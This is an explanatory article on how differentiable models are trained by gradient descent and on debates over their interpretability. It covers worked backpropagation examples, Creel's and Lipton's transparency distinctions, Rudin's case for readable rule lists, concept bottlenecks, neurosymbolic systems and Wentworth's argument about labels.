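# Interpretability and auditability of differentiable models trained by gradient descent

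## How a model is composed and trained by gradient descent

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. A model is auditable to the extent that someone who did not build it can check claims about it against evidence. Interpretability and auditability are hardest to achieve in neural networks, the models behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetical steps whose results depend on internal numbers called parameters, or weights. Large networks have billions of them. Programmers write the steps and use gradient descent to set the parameters. This training procedure starts from more or less arbitrary values and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the network's error on a set of examples.

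Training produces a working procedure that no person wrote, and people disagree about how much that matters. Some researchers want models for serious decisions to consist of explicit rules or short formulas. Others doubt that large sets of rules stay readable, expect patient reverse engineering to explain trained networks, or think an auditor can check a model well enough without a full explanation of it. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what gradient descent determines and what it leaves open, which a model with two weights can illustrate.

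### Steps that each have a derivative

A differentiable model is a function composed of steps that each have a derivative, so one can compute how every internal number affects the error. Blondel and Roulet (2024), in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, write such a model as a recursion. The input is the first state, each step computes the next state from the current state and the step's own weights, and the last state is the output.

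Each of these functions is a layer. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A common choice is relu, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without this nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Each number a layer outputs is the activation of one unit, or neuron.

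A final function, the loss, compares the output with the right answer and returns one number, which is larger the worse the output is. Training is "end to end", meaning that all the layers change together to reduce that number. This is probably the most important detail for interpretability, because the loss constrains what the chain computes as a whole but does not assign meanings to the numbers in the middle. A programmer who writes a tax calculator names a variable "taxable income" and knows what it holds, whereas the neurons between input and output have no such names. If a neuron does track something recognisable, that is because tracking it happened to help reduce the loss.

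Neural networks are the most common differentiable models, but Tao, Tong and Tan (2026), in *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming*, describe a wider practice of building complex programs out of differentiable functions, with solvers and data structures among the parts. Some ordinary programming constructs don't have useful derivatives everywhere. Relu has no derivative at zero, where its slope changes abruptly, so software assigns it one. An if-then rule is harder to handle because its output stays flat and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no direction to move in. One remedy is to smooth the rule, for instance by running both branches and blending their results with weights that sum to one. Blondel and Roulet observe that making a program differentiable usually means putting a probability distribution over the program or its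 parts, which may be one reason people mistake differentiable models for probabilistic ones.

### The chain rule, run backwards

Gradient descent improves the weights using the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight. An optimiser without derivatives can only try values and compare the results, which Blondel and Roulet consider practical for up to around ten parameters. A crude way to estimate the derivatives is to nudge each weight in turn and run the model again. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that this takes about as many runs as there are weights and suffers from rounding errors.

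The chain rule of calculus offers something much better. It states that the derivative of a chain of steps is the product of the derivatives of the steps, and reverse-mode automatic differentiation applies it from the loss back towards the input:

1. A forward pass computes the output and keeps every intermediate value.
2. A backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.
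3. At each layer, the backward pass combines the derivative it has reached with the stored values. This gives the derivatives for that layer's own weights, which go into the gradient, and the derivative for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs.

One forward and one backward pass yield the whole gradient, however many weights there are. Together they take roughly as much computation as running the model a few times. For functions made only of additions and multiplications, the Baur–Strassen theorem shows that computing the gradient takes at most five times as many operations as computing the function itself. Blondel and Roulet regard this efficiency as the pillar of modern machine learning. In neural networks, the procedure is called backpropagation. Several researchers invented it independently before a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and co-authors popularized it.

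The example model y = w2·relu(w1·x) has one neuron and two weights, which start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1.5. Its only training example is the input x = 2 with the target 3. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 3)². The step size is 0.1, so each weight moves by 0.1 times its gradient. We write a for w1·x and h for relu(a). The forward pass fills the middle column of the table from the bottom up, and the backward pass fills the right-hand column from the top down.

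| Quantity | Value | Derivative of the loss with respect to it |
|---|---|---|
| y = w2·h | 1.5 | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 |
| w2 | 1.5 | −1.5 × h = −1.5 |
| h = relu(a) | 1 | −1.5 × w2 = −2.25 |
| a = w1·x | 1 | −2.25 × 1 = −2.25 |
| w1 | 0.5 | −2.25 × x = −4.5 |

The factor of 1 in the fourth row is the slope of relu for a positive input. Both weights have negative gradients, −4.5 for w1 and −1.5 for w2, so raising either lowers the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a tenth of each gradient from its weight, which moves w1 from 0.5 to 0.95 and w2 from 1.5 to 1.65. The output is now 1.65 × 1.9 = 3.135, and the loss has fallen from 1.125 to about 0.009. The step overshot slightly, so the next gradients are positive and both weights come down a little. After a few more rounds they settle near 0.92 and 1.63.

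A bad initial weight can stop training. If w1 begins at −0.5, relu returns zero, both gradients are zero, and the weights don't change even though the loss is 4.5. Larger networks use the same arithmetic with more layers and billions of weights, and usually average the gradient over a random batch of examples at each step.

### What the data leave open

Swapping the starting weights, so that w1 = 1.5 and w2 = 0.5, again gives a first output of 1.5 and a loss of 1.125. The loss is the same as in the first run at every step, but the weights settle near 1.63 and 0.92. The two training runs therefore produce models that behave the same but have different weights.

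Every positive pair with w1·w2 = 1.5 fits the example equally well, and more data would not help choose among them. As long as w1 is positive, w2·relu(w1·x) equals w1·w2·relu(x), so all these pairs compute the same function at every input. The starting point determines which pair training reaches. With very small steps, the difference between the squares of the two weights would stay at its initial value throughout training, and that difference and the product together determine both weights.

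Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, state that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. They suggest describing the network instead by the product of the weights along each path from input to output, which this rescaling doesn't change. The two-weight model has one path, and its product, 1.5, is the quantity that the data determine. For a large network this description is much longer, because there are vastly more paths than weights.

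Like rescaling, reordering the neurons in a layer changes a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. For a network with one hidden layer, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor per neuron and as many equivalent arrangements as there are ways to order the neurons, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

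The many equivalent settings of a relu layer's weights hinder interpretation less than their number suggests. Reordering and rescaling neurons changes their labels and units, but each neuron still responds to the same inputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such equivalences across architectures, including a more troublesome one in attention, a component of language models. In attention, each position in a text gathers information from other positions by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. One can mix the coordinates of the queries by any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the keys, and leave the output exactly the same. Only the comparison between query and key therefore has meaning, and an analyst who assigned a concept to a single coordinate of a query would be describing an accident of training.

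Mathematicians have shown for some designs that the known equivalences are the only ones. For example, two networks that use tanh as their activation function and compute the same function must, under certain conditions, be identical up to reordering and sign changes. For ReLU networks, Zhao and colleagues report work on "hidden" equivalences beyond reordering and rescaling. In experiments, these became more likely as networks got deeper and less likely as they got wider. They also cite a finding that separately trained networks look more alike once researchers factor out order and scale, so some of the apparent variety among trained networks is only a difference in labelling. These results concern different sets of weights that compute the same function, not whether a single fixed set of weights admits more than one explanation.

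### From two weights to a language model

The same procedure can train a language model, whose output is a list of scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next in the training text, and backpropagation computes the gradient used to update the parameters. To produce text, a program runs the trained network, draws one token at random according to the probabilities (called sampling), appends it to the text and runs the network again.

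Blondel and Roulet assume that a differentiable program returns identical values for identical arguments. A trained language model broadly fits that description, since the same text produces the same probabilities. Randomness enters afterwards, when a token is drawn from those probabilities. An operator can replace the draw by always taking the most probable token. The output then involves no deliberate randomness, but the weights are unchanged and the network is no easier to read.

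### Learned or written, probabilistic or not

A model is learned if an optimiser set its contents from data, and written if a person composed them. Separately, a model is probabilistic if it defines a probability distribution over outcomes, and non-probabilistic if it returns a decision or a score without defining one. All four combinations exist. People who complain that AI is an opaque guessing machine and propose rules as the solution confuse these two distinctions.

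| | Probabilistic | Non-probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned** | Language model: a probability for every possible next token | Energy-based model: a score for each candidate answer, of which the lowest wins |
| **Written** | Hand-built Bayesian network: variables linked by probabilities that an expert chose | Rule system: if-then rules that return a decision |

The hand-built Bayesian network is the least familiar of these outside the field. Suppose a doctor builds one from three estimates: 5 per cent of patients have flu, 90 per cent of patients with flu have a fever, and 10 per cent of patients without flu have one. For a patient with a fever, the probability of flu is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 per cent. The answer is a probability, and anyone can inspect the three estimates, dispute them, and redo the division. A rule system for the same task might read "if fever and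 cough, then test for flu", which involves no probabilities.

Sources disagree about whether energy-based models are probabilistic. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) presents them as an alternative to probabilistic models, because choosing an answer requires only that the right one have the lowest energy, and *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models* (2017) also describes a non-probabilistic kind. But Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, use "non-normalized probabilistic models" as another name for the whole family. The disagreement is mostly about a last step, which turns energies into probabilities by exponentiating their negatives and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only two possible answers have energies of 1 and 3, the first gets a probability of about 0.88. Computing the sum is often infeasible when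 there are very many possible answers. The step doesn't change the layers that produce the energies, so the same learned network can be probabilistic or not, and it would be strange if its readability depended on that.

A system written by people can also be unclear. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, discusses climate models, which grow over many years as scientists add sub-models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. To make the sub-models work together, programmers insert kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation. Eventually the program no longer follows the algorithm it appears to follow, and nobody can state what the whole program computes, even though people wrote every line.

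Learning does not necessarily make a model opaque either, since the two-weight model is learned and anybody can read it. Much of the difficulty seems to come from size and from intermediate quantities that nobody gave a meaning. Opacity and probability are therefore separate properties, and removing one from a system does not necessarily remove the other. Anyone who wants to reproduce a sampled output does, however, need a record of the random draws.

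### Trace, explanation and audit

A trace is a record of the steps that computed one particular output. For the two-weight model before training, with the input 2, the trace consists of a = 1, h = 1 and y = 1.5, together with the operations that produced them. Baydin and colleagues use the term "evaluation trace" for the list of elementary operations in a run, with their values. Another name for this list, the Wengert list, goes back to a 1964 paper. Backpropagation requires this record because the backward pass uses the stored values. Training therefore produces a trace for every example it processes, so the common remark that neural networks keep no record of how they reach an answer is, taken literally, mistaken.

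Keeping the record takes memory, but a program can store only part of it and recompute the rest when needed, a technique known as checkpointing. This works because repeating a step with the same input gives the same result. In a chain of eight steps, a program that stores the input of every step needs eight memory slots and seven evaluations for the backward pass. A program that stores only the first input needs one slot but 28 evaluations, because it must repeatedly start again from that input. Blondel and Roulet describe an intermediate scheme that repeatedly splits the chain in half and needs three slots and 12 evaluations.

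An explanation is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. "The model multiplies positive inputs by one and a half and returns zero for the rest" explains the trained two-weight model. An explanation can be wrong even when the trace of the computation is accurate, and a complete trace may explain nothing. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, suggested that a computation would become transparent if one slowed it down until a person could examine each step. Creel objects that for a long program this could take more than a lifetime, and that even someone who finished might not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. The second objection is more important for neural networks, because each step is a multiplication, an addition or a bend, and is easy to check.

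An audit checks claims about a model against evidence, and is done by someone other than the model's builders. It need not involve a trace or produce an explanation. Suppose the builder of the two-weight model claims that its output is never negative. An auditor with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, might try −10, 0, 2 and a thousand other values. If no output were negative, the auditor would have good evidence for the claim, but not proof. An auditor with white-box access, who can also see the weights and internal activations, could prove the claim, because relu never returns a negative number and w2 is positive. Such proofs are rarely this easy for a network with billions of weights.

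### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Creel's paper also supplies a vocabulary for saying what exactly is missing when a system is opaque. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm.
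- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data.

In the trained two-weight model, the algorithm is "one and a half times any positive input, otherwise zero". Its realisation is the pair of weights 0.92 and 1.63, or 1.63 and 0.92 after the other training run. With the first pair, a run on the input 2 produces the intermediate value 1.84 and an output close to 3. A reader cannot work out which pair of weights the model uses from the algorithm alone, or what the model does with −7 from the record of one run alone.

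Creel's main claim is that a person can have any one of the three without the others, and she supports it with examples from hand-written software. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages and found coding errors that the field had overlooked. They understood the algorithm, but the code implemented it incorrectly. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this, because the fault occurs while the program runs. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) has since worked towards a more comprehensive taxonomy, arguing that the best strategy for making a system transparent varies from case to case.

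In Creel's scheme, neural networks have a fair amount of structural and run transparency, because anyone with the weights and an input can follow the response of every neuron through the layers, at least in a smaller network. They lack functional transparency. Creel adds in a note that a machine-learning system contains two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. The first is gradient descent, which can be written out on a page. The second exists only as weights, and people who ask how a network works are nearly always asking about this second algorithm.

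The boundaries between the three kinds of transparency blur somewhat once a model is learned, because the training data help to make the algorithm, whereas in ordinary software the algorithm exists before the data pass through it. Creel discusses an experiment in which Google researchers started from images of random noise and altered them step by step to raise an image classifier's score for "dumbbell". The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms attached, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting the weight. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, since it exposed a feature of the training data. But the association with forearms also affects how the classifier scores any new photograph, so it is part of the learned algorithm too, and one could just as reasonably call the finding partial functional transparency.

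## The view that models should be readable by design

Gradient descent produces an algorithm that exists only as weights. Some people would avoid such algorithms wherever someone will have to justify the decisions. They think a person should be able to read the model, which might be a few rules or a sum of points, so that the procedure that produced a decision also explains it. Some of them would keep neural networks out of parole and credit decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Others use a neural network only for recognition and write the reasoning themselves.

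### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of training a black box, then fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs and presenting that as the explanation. By "black box" she means a function that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to comprehend.

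Her central claim is that such explanations "must be wrong". If the explanatory model matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant cannot tell whether his case is one of them.

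A second model can closely match the outputs of the model it is meant to explain and still use different inputs. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A second model could reproduce many of those predictions with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the first model never uses race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used for bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this inference was a mistake. The linear model's coefficients could not establish whether COMPAS itself used race.

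By an explanation, Rudin means a simplified copy that reproduces the black box's outputs. Her argument rules out relying on such a copy in any particular case, which is what a judge or a loan applicant cares about. It doesn't rule out true partial statements about a black box. For example, the statement that the two-weight model never returns a negative number is correct, though it leaves out nearly everything about that model.

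Rudin also has more practical complaints about COMPAS. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistyped one entry in a hundred, more than half of questionnaires would contain an error. The score also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but many may not know it is missing. A short published model would make the omission obvious. Rudin suspects that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it.

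Rudin expects a readable model to exist for a given problem because a finite data set usually admits many models of nearly equal accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that, if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data, and how often it holds is an empirical question. She also considers a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists.

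### A rule list, line by line

Her main example comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years. The result has three rules and a default, and the first rule whose condition is true settles the prediction. Here is the whole model, applied to a man of 22 with five prior offences:

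| Line | Condition | This man | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18–20 and male: predict arrest | Male, but 22 | False, continue |
| 2 | Aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest | 22, but five offences | False, continue |
| 3 | More than 3 prior offences: predict arrest | Five offences | True, predict arrest |
| 4 | Otherwise: predict no arrest | | Not reached |

The trace in the right-hand columns is a complete explanation of the prediction. His sex made no difference, and with one prior offence instead of five the prediction would have been "no arrest". A defence lawyer who knows no machine learning could also criticise the list. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record because of his age and sex alone, and it predicts arrest for someone with three prior offences at 23 but not at 24.

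Gradient descent could not have found this list directly. CORELS instead searches for the list that minimises the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. For every unfinished list, the algorithm computes the best score that any continuation could achieve. If that score is worse than the best complete list's score so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When no unfinished lists remain, the leading complete list is provably the best of its kind on the training data. The proof doesn't cover performance on new people, and Angelino and colleagues warn that the lists are predictive, not causal, and so unsuitable for making policy.

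Decision trees, in which each answer leads to a further question, can be rewritten as equivalent rule lists, and every rule list is already a tree. Both can grow long, but Rudin points out that a long model's individual decisions may still have short explanations. A lender's model might contain hundreds of clauses of the form "deny if the applicant has a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades", but a rejected applicant needs to see only one clause that applied to her. An approval has no such short explanation, because explaining it would mean checking that every clause was false.

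### Points, curves and concepts

An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input, or sometimes from a pair of inputs, and adds them up. A reader can plot each contribution as a curve and see how changing one input affects the total. If the contributions are small whole numbers, the result is a scoring system of the kind doctors have long written by hand. Rudin gives a five-line example that predicts rearrest within three years. It adds a point for being 18 to 24 on release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds points for various prior arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, 0 means 26.9 per cent and 1 means 50 per cent. A reader can therefore work out by hand that someone released at 22 with no prior arrests has a predicted risk of 50 per cent, and someone released at 45 with none has a predicted risk of 11.9 per cent.

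A rule is readable only if its inputs already mean something to people. An x-ray consists of pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing. For images, Rudin's group has built classifiers that compare parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs and choose the species by a weighted sum of the similarities. The user can look at the matching heads and feathers, but the measure of similarity is itself learned.

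A concept bottleneck puts named quantities in the middle of the network. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)), where g predicts a set of human-chosen concepts from the input x, and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To predict the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays, they used ten clinical findings as concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They built g by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to ten neurons and adding a loss term that penalises the difference between each neuron's output and the radiologist's value for its finding. This term gives each neuron a meaning, but it requires concept labels for the training images.

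A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite that number and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted findings with recorded ones. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But when they trained f and g together and gave the concepts too little weight, corrections slightly increased the error, presumably because the neurons no longer tracked the findings they were named after. In the x-ray experiments, f was also a small three-layer network, so the step from findings to grade was not readable even though the findings were. When the researchers replaced f with a single linear layer, corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

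### Networks that supply facts to a logic engine

Neurosymbolic systems replace f with explicit rules. In *DeepProbLog* (2018), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues extend a logic programming language with neural predicates, which are statements such as "this image shows a 3" whose probabilities come from a network. They trained one system on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The programmer wrote the rule for addition, and the network had to learn to recognise the digits. The same network could then be used in a program that adds longer numbers, with no further training.

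Gradient descent can train a system that combines a neural network with logical rules, even when the rules have no useful derivative. Training needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and there are ways to get it without differentiating the reasoning. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists the contrary view among the field's misconceptions.

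In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a player flips two coins and draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network must learn to recognise heads from pictures of the coins, but the training data record only wins and losses. Suppose the network currently gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and the ball has a 0.5 probability of being red.

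1. The player loses only if both coins show tails and the ball is blue, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. The probability of winning is therefore 0.96.
2. That number varies smoothly with the network's outputs. Raising the first coin's probability of heads slightly raises the probability of winning by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times as much.
3. If the player in fact won, the loss is −log 0.96, and its derivative with respect to the first coin's probability is −0.4/0.96, or about −0.417.
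4. Ordinary backpropagation carries this derivative into the network.

The rule still switches abruptly between true and false, but the probability that it holds changes smoothly. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) expresses the probability of an answer in general form as a sum of products of the network's probabilities, with one product for each combination of symbols that leads to that answer. The logic only determines which products belong in the sum. There can be exponentially many, so the method checks at each stage whether the symbols fixed so far already determine the answer. In the game, heads on the first coin determines it, so the method doesn't need to examine the other coin or the ball.

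*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) uses the logic engine to produce training labels instead. Given that the player won, the probability that the first coin showed heads rises from 0.9 to 0.9/0.96 = 0.9375. The network then trains towards 0.9375 as if a person had supplied that label, and no derivative passes through the logic. The gradient is −(0.9375/0.9 − 0.0625/0.1), which is again about −0.417. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever the engine computes these probabilities exactly. An approximate engine also works, but it changes the labels the network learns from.

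### Checkpoints during the computation

An explanation after the fact may come too late for systems that act, such as a program that pays refunds. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, therefore proposes that a model's architecture include several intermediate checkpoints that the model passes through as it computes an output. People should be able to understand the values at these checkpoints without extra tools, and changing a value must change what follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service system exposes the refund amount as one such value. An auditor can inspect and correct it before the payment goes out, and the later steps then use the corrected figure.

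Yang presents this as the least demanding requirement that would be sufficient. A single checkpoint, as in a concept bottleneck, shows only one of a computation's many stages, so an auditor may see that something has gone wrong but not where. Requiring readability throughout would be too demanding. Yang accepts the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them, and infers that giving every internal direction a single meaning would drastically reduce what the network can represent. The paper reports no experiments of its own. Yang concedes that most existing neurosymbolic models are small and specialised, and that no one has a symbolic vocabulary as broad as the range of subjects a language model covers.

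Regulated industries already have part of the vocabulary that a readable model needs. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses drug manufacturers, who must classify, investigate and correct every production fault according to a formal process model. In the paper's design, the process model determines the next step and a language model only carries it out. When the language model classifies a fault, it must return "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" must trigger a notice to the regulator. Software checks both conditions and prompts the language model again if either fails. This design makes it impossible to skip an approval, but the checks don't catch a critical fault misclassified as minor, because "minor" is a valid answer.

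### The part that stays opaque

That last case points to the most serious objection to hybrid systems, which is that a network assigns the symbols in a way nobody can read. The reasoning from "red light" to "stop" may be sound even when the network has applied the symbol "red light" to something else.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such failures reasoning shortcuts. Their example is a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", trained only on whether stopping was correct. The network can learn to report a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, because the car stops either way and the loss is the same. The system would then explain the stop by citing a red light that isn't there. The consequences are worse if an engineer reuses the network in an emergency vehicle that may proceed whenever the road is clear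 of pedestrians, because the vehicle could drive at one. In a more extreme example from Marra and colleagues, the only training signal is that the digits in two images must add up to the digit in a third, and a network can satisfy it by calling every image a zero.

As with the two-weight model, the data leave the middle open, only now the middle carries English names that invite trust. (Some critics go further and doubt that such names ever amount to more than labels.)

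Proponents concede part of this. Marra and colleagues accept that a symbolic trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols, and they suggest reverse engineering the network for that. Separating the network from the symbolic computation still makes the problem smaller. An auditor can test whether the network recognizes red lights by running it on a thousand labelled photographs, without examining its internals. A network that goes straight from pixels to "stop" has no such intermediate output to check. Koh and colleagues recommend this kind of test for concept bottlenecks but caution that test images may share the accidental correlations of the training images. If every pedestrian in the test set stood at a red light, the test would not detect that a network mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

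A few labels can also remove some shortcuts during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that compares inputs with one labelled example of each concept. The method raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts, which counts both missed and false detections, from 4 to 96 per cent on a digit task and from 25 to 94 per cent on a second benchmark. The supporting theory assumes that examples of the same concept cluster together inside the network, but examples from street scenes may cluster less neatly. Marconato and colleagues still regard preventing shortcuts without heavy annotation as an open problem.

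When the governing equations are known, designers can limit how much the opaque part of a model affects its output. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model*, forecast floods and river flow with declared rules and equations plus an optional learned correction that cannot exceed a preset size. The system records each component's contribution at every step, and in their tests the faulty component could be identified from these records every time. The learned correction roughly halved the error when the declared equations were biased, and otherwise added little. However, few problems in law or medicine have such equations.

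There is less evidence on whether people can use the symbolic part. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning. Hybrid systems accounted for 45 per cent of them, and their share has grown since 2020, but few studies involved human subjects. In most of this work, the people who designed a model are the ones who judge it readable.

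## The view that no formalism stays readable at scale

Rule lists and concept bottlenecks are readable partly because their designers attached words such as "prior offences" and "bone spur" to particular quantities. Some researchers think these words account for most of the readability. In their view, rule systems and networks of probabilities look clear because the usual examples are small and carefully labelled, and a system of either kind large enough to do what a modern neural network does would be just as hard to read. They therefore doubt that switching from neural networks to another kind of model would help much.

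### The sprinkler diagram without its labels

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that no formalism stays readable at scale in a short forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He starts from a causal diagram of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a Bayesian network whose arrows run from causes to effects. In this diagram, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

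Wentworth gives no probabilities, but invented ones can show what such a diagram can do. Suppose spring and summer are equally likely. The probability of rain is 0.6 in spring and 0.2 in summer, and the probability of the sprinkler running is 0.1 in spring and 0.5 in summer. The sidewalk is wet if it rains, the sprinkler runs, or both.

1. The sidewalk stays dry with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in spring and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in summer, so overall it is wet with probability 0.62.
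2. Rain has an overall probability of 0.4 and always wets the sidewalk. Given a wet sidewalk, the probability that it rained is therefore 0.4/0.62, or about 0.65.
3. If the sprinkler turns out to have been running, the probability of rain drops to 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27. The sprinkler already accounts for the water, and it also makes summer more likely.

A sensible person would reason in much the same way, so the diagram seems easy to interpret. But none of the arithmetic uses the labels. Wentworth replaces them with random strings, and also observes that the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep:

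| Original label | Random string | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Season | kq7 | Season |
| Rain | vx2 | Hot bedroom |
| Sprinkler | tm9 | Late exercise |
| Wet sidewalk | bz4 | Bad night's sleep |
| Slippery sidewalk | hr1 | Unproductive day |

The software still computes that vx2 has a probability of 0.65 given bz4, and 0.27 once tm9 is known as well. To find out what vx2 stands for, a reader would have to compare its values with events in the world. Researchers have to do the same to establish that a neuron responds to trees. Wentworth thinks interpretability consists of connecting a model's internal quantities to things outside it, and concludes that neural networks are no worse than the alternatives in this respect. He even suggests that the success of neural networks is lucky, because nobody assumes they know what an unnamed neuron means.

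### Which steps occur and what the symbols refer to

Someone who has only the random strings can still redo every calculation and see that vx2 affects hr1 only through bz4, but she can't tell what the model is about. Ash Gray, a commenter under the post, therefore separated two questions that "interpretability" covers: how a model's components interact to produce its output, and whether their labels match features of the real world. xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT working on probabilistic programming, which expresses statistical models as programs, drew a similar distinction between structural and naming interpretability. Wentworth's argument is strong on naming but barely addresses structure.

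The Go-playing program AlphaGo illustrates the difference. *Limits to Legibility* divides it into a tree search, which tries out moves and replies, and a neural network. The search is easy to follow because its reasoning is a sequence of board positions, each of which a Go player understands as an arrangement of stones. One could also list every multiplication in the network, but the resulting numbers don't come with a similar meaning.

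Others think symbolic models and neural networks also differ in reference. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, an essay on the website of the Association for Computing Machinery, relies on a 1988 paper by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Symbols have a syntax with a matching semantics, so anyone who knows what "red" and "square" mean can work out what "red square" means. According to the essay, neural networks have no such structures, so their internal representations aren't signs of anything interpretable. This would be a real advantage for symbolic models, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's argument, because rules for combining meanings don't determine what the basic symbols refer to. The random strings combine just as well as the English words did. Looking inside a network is also a better way to find out whether its internal representations correspond to anything.

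### Simulating, decomposing and training

Zachary Lipton had earlier questioned the common claim that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the claim is meaningless until someone says which kind of interpretability they want. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure: for a linear model one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, and for deep networks Lipton knew of no such guarantee. (The name is a little confusing, since Creel's functional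 transparency is about the algorithm that the trained model runs.)

The label argument counts only against decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation of each part, because the labels appeared to supply that explanation. A person with a pencil can simulate the sprinkler diagram equally well when random strings replace its labels, and a proof that training converges does not depend on the variables' names.

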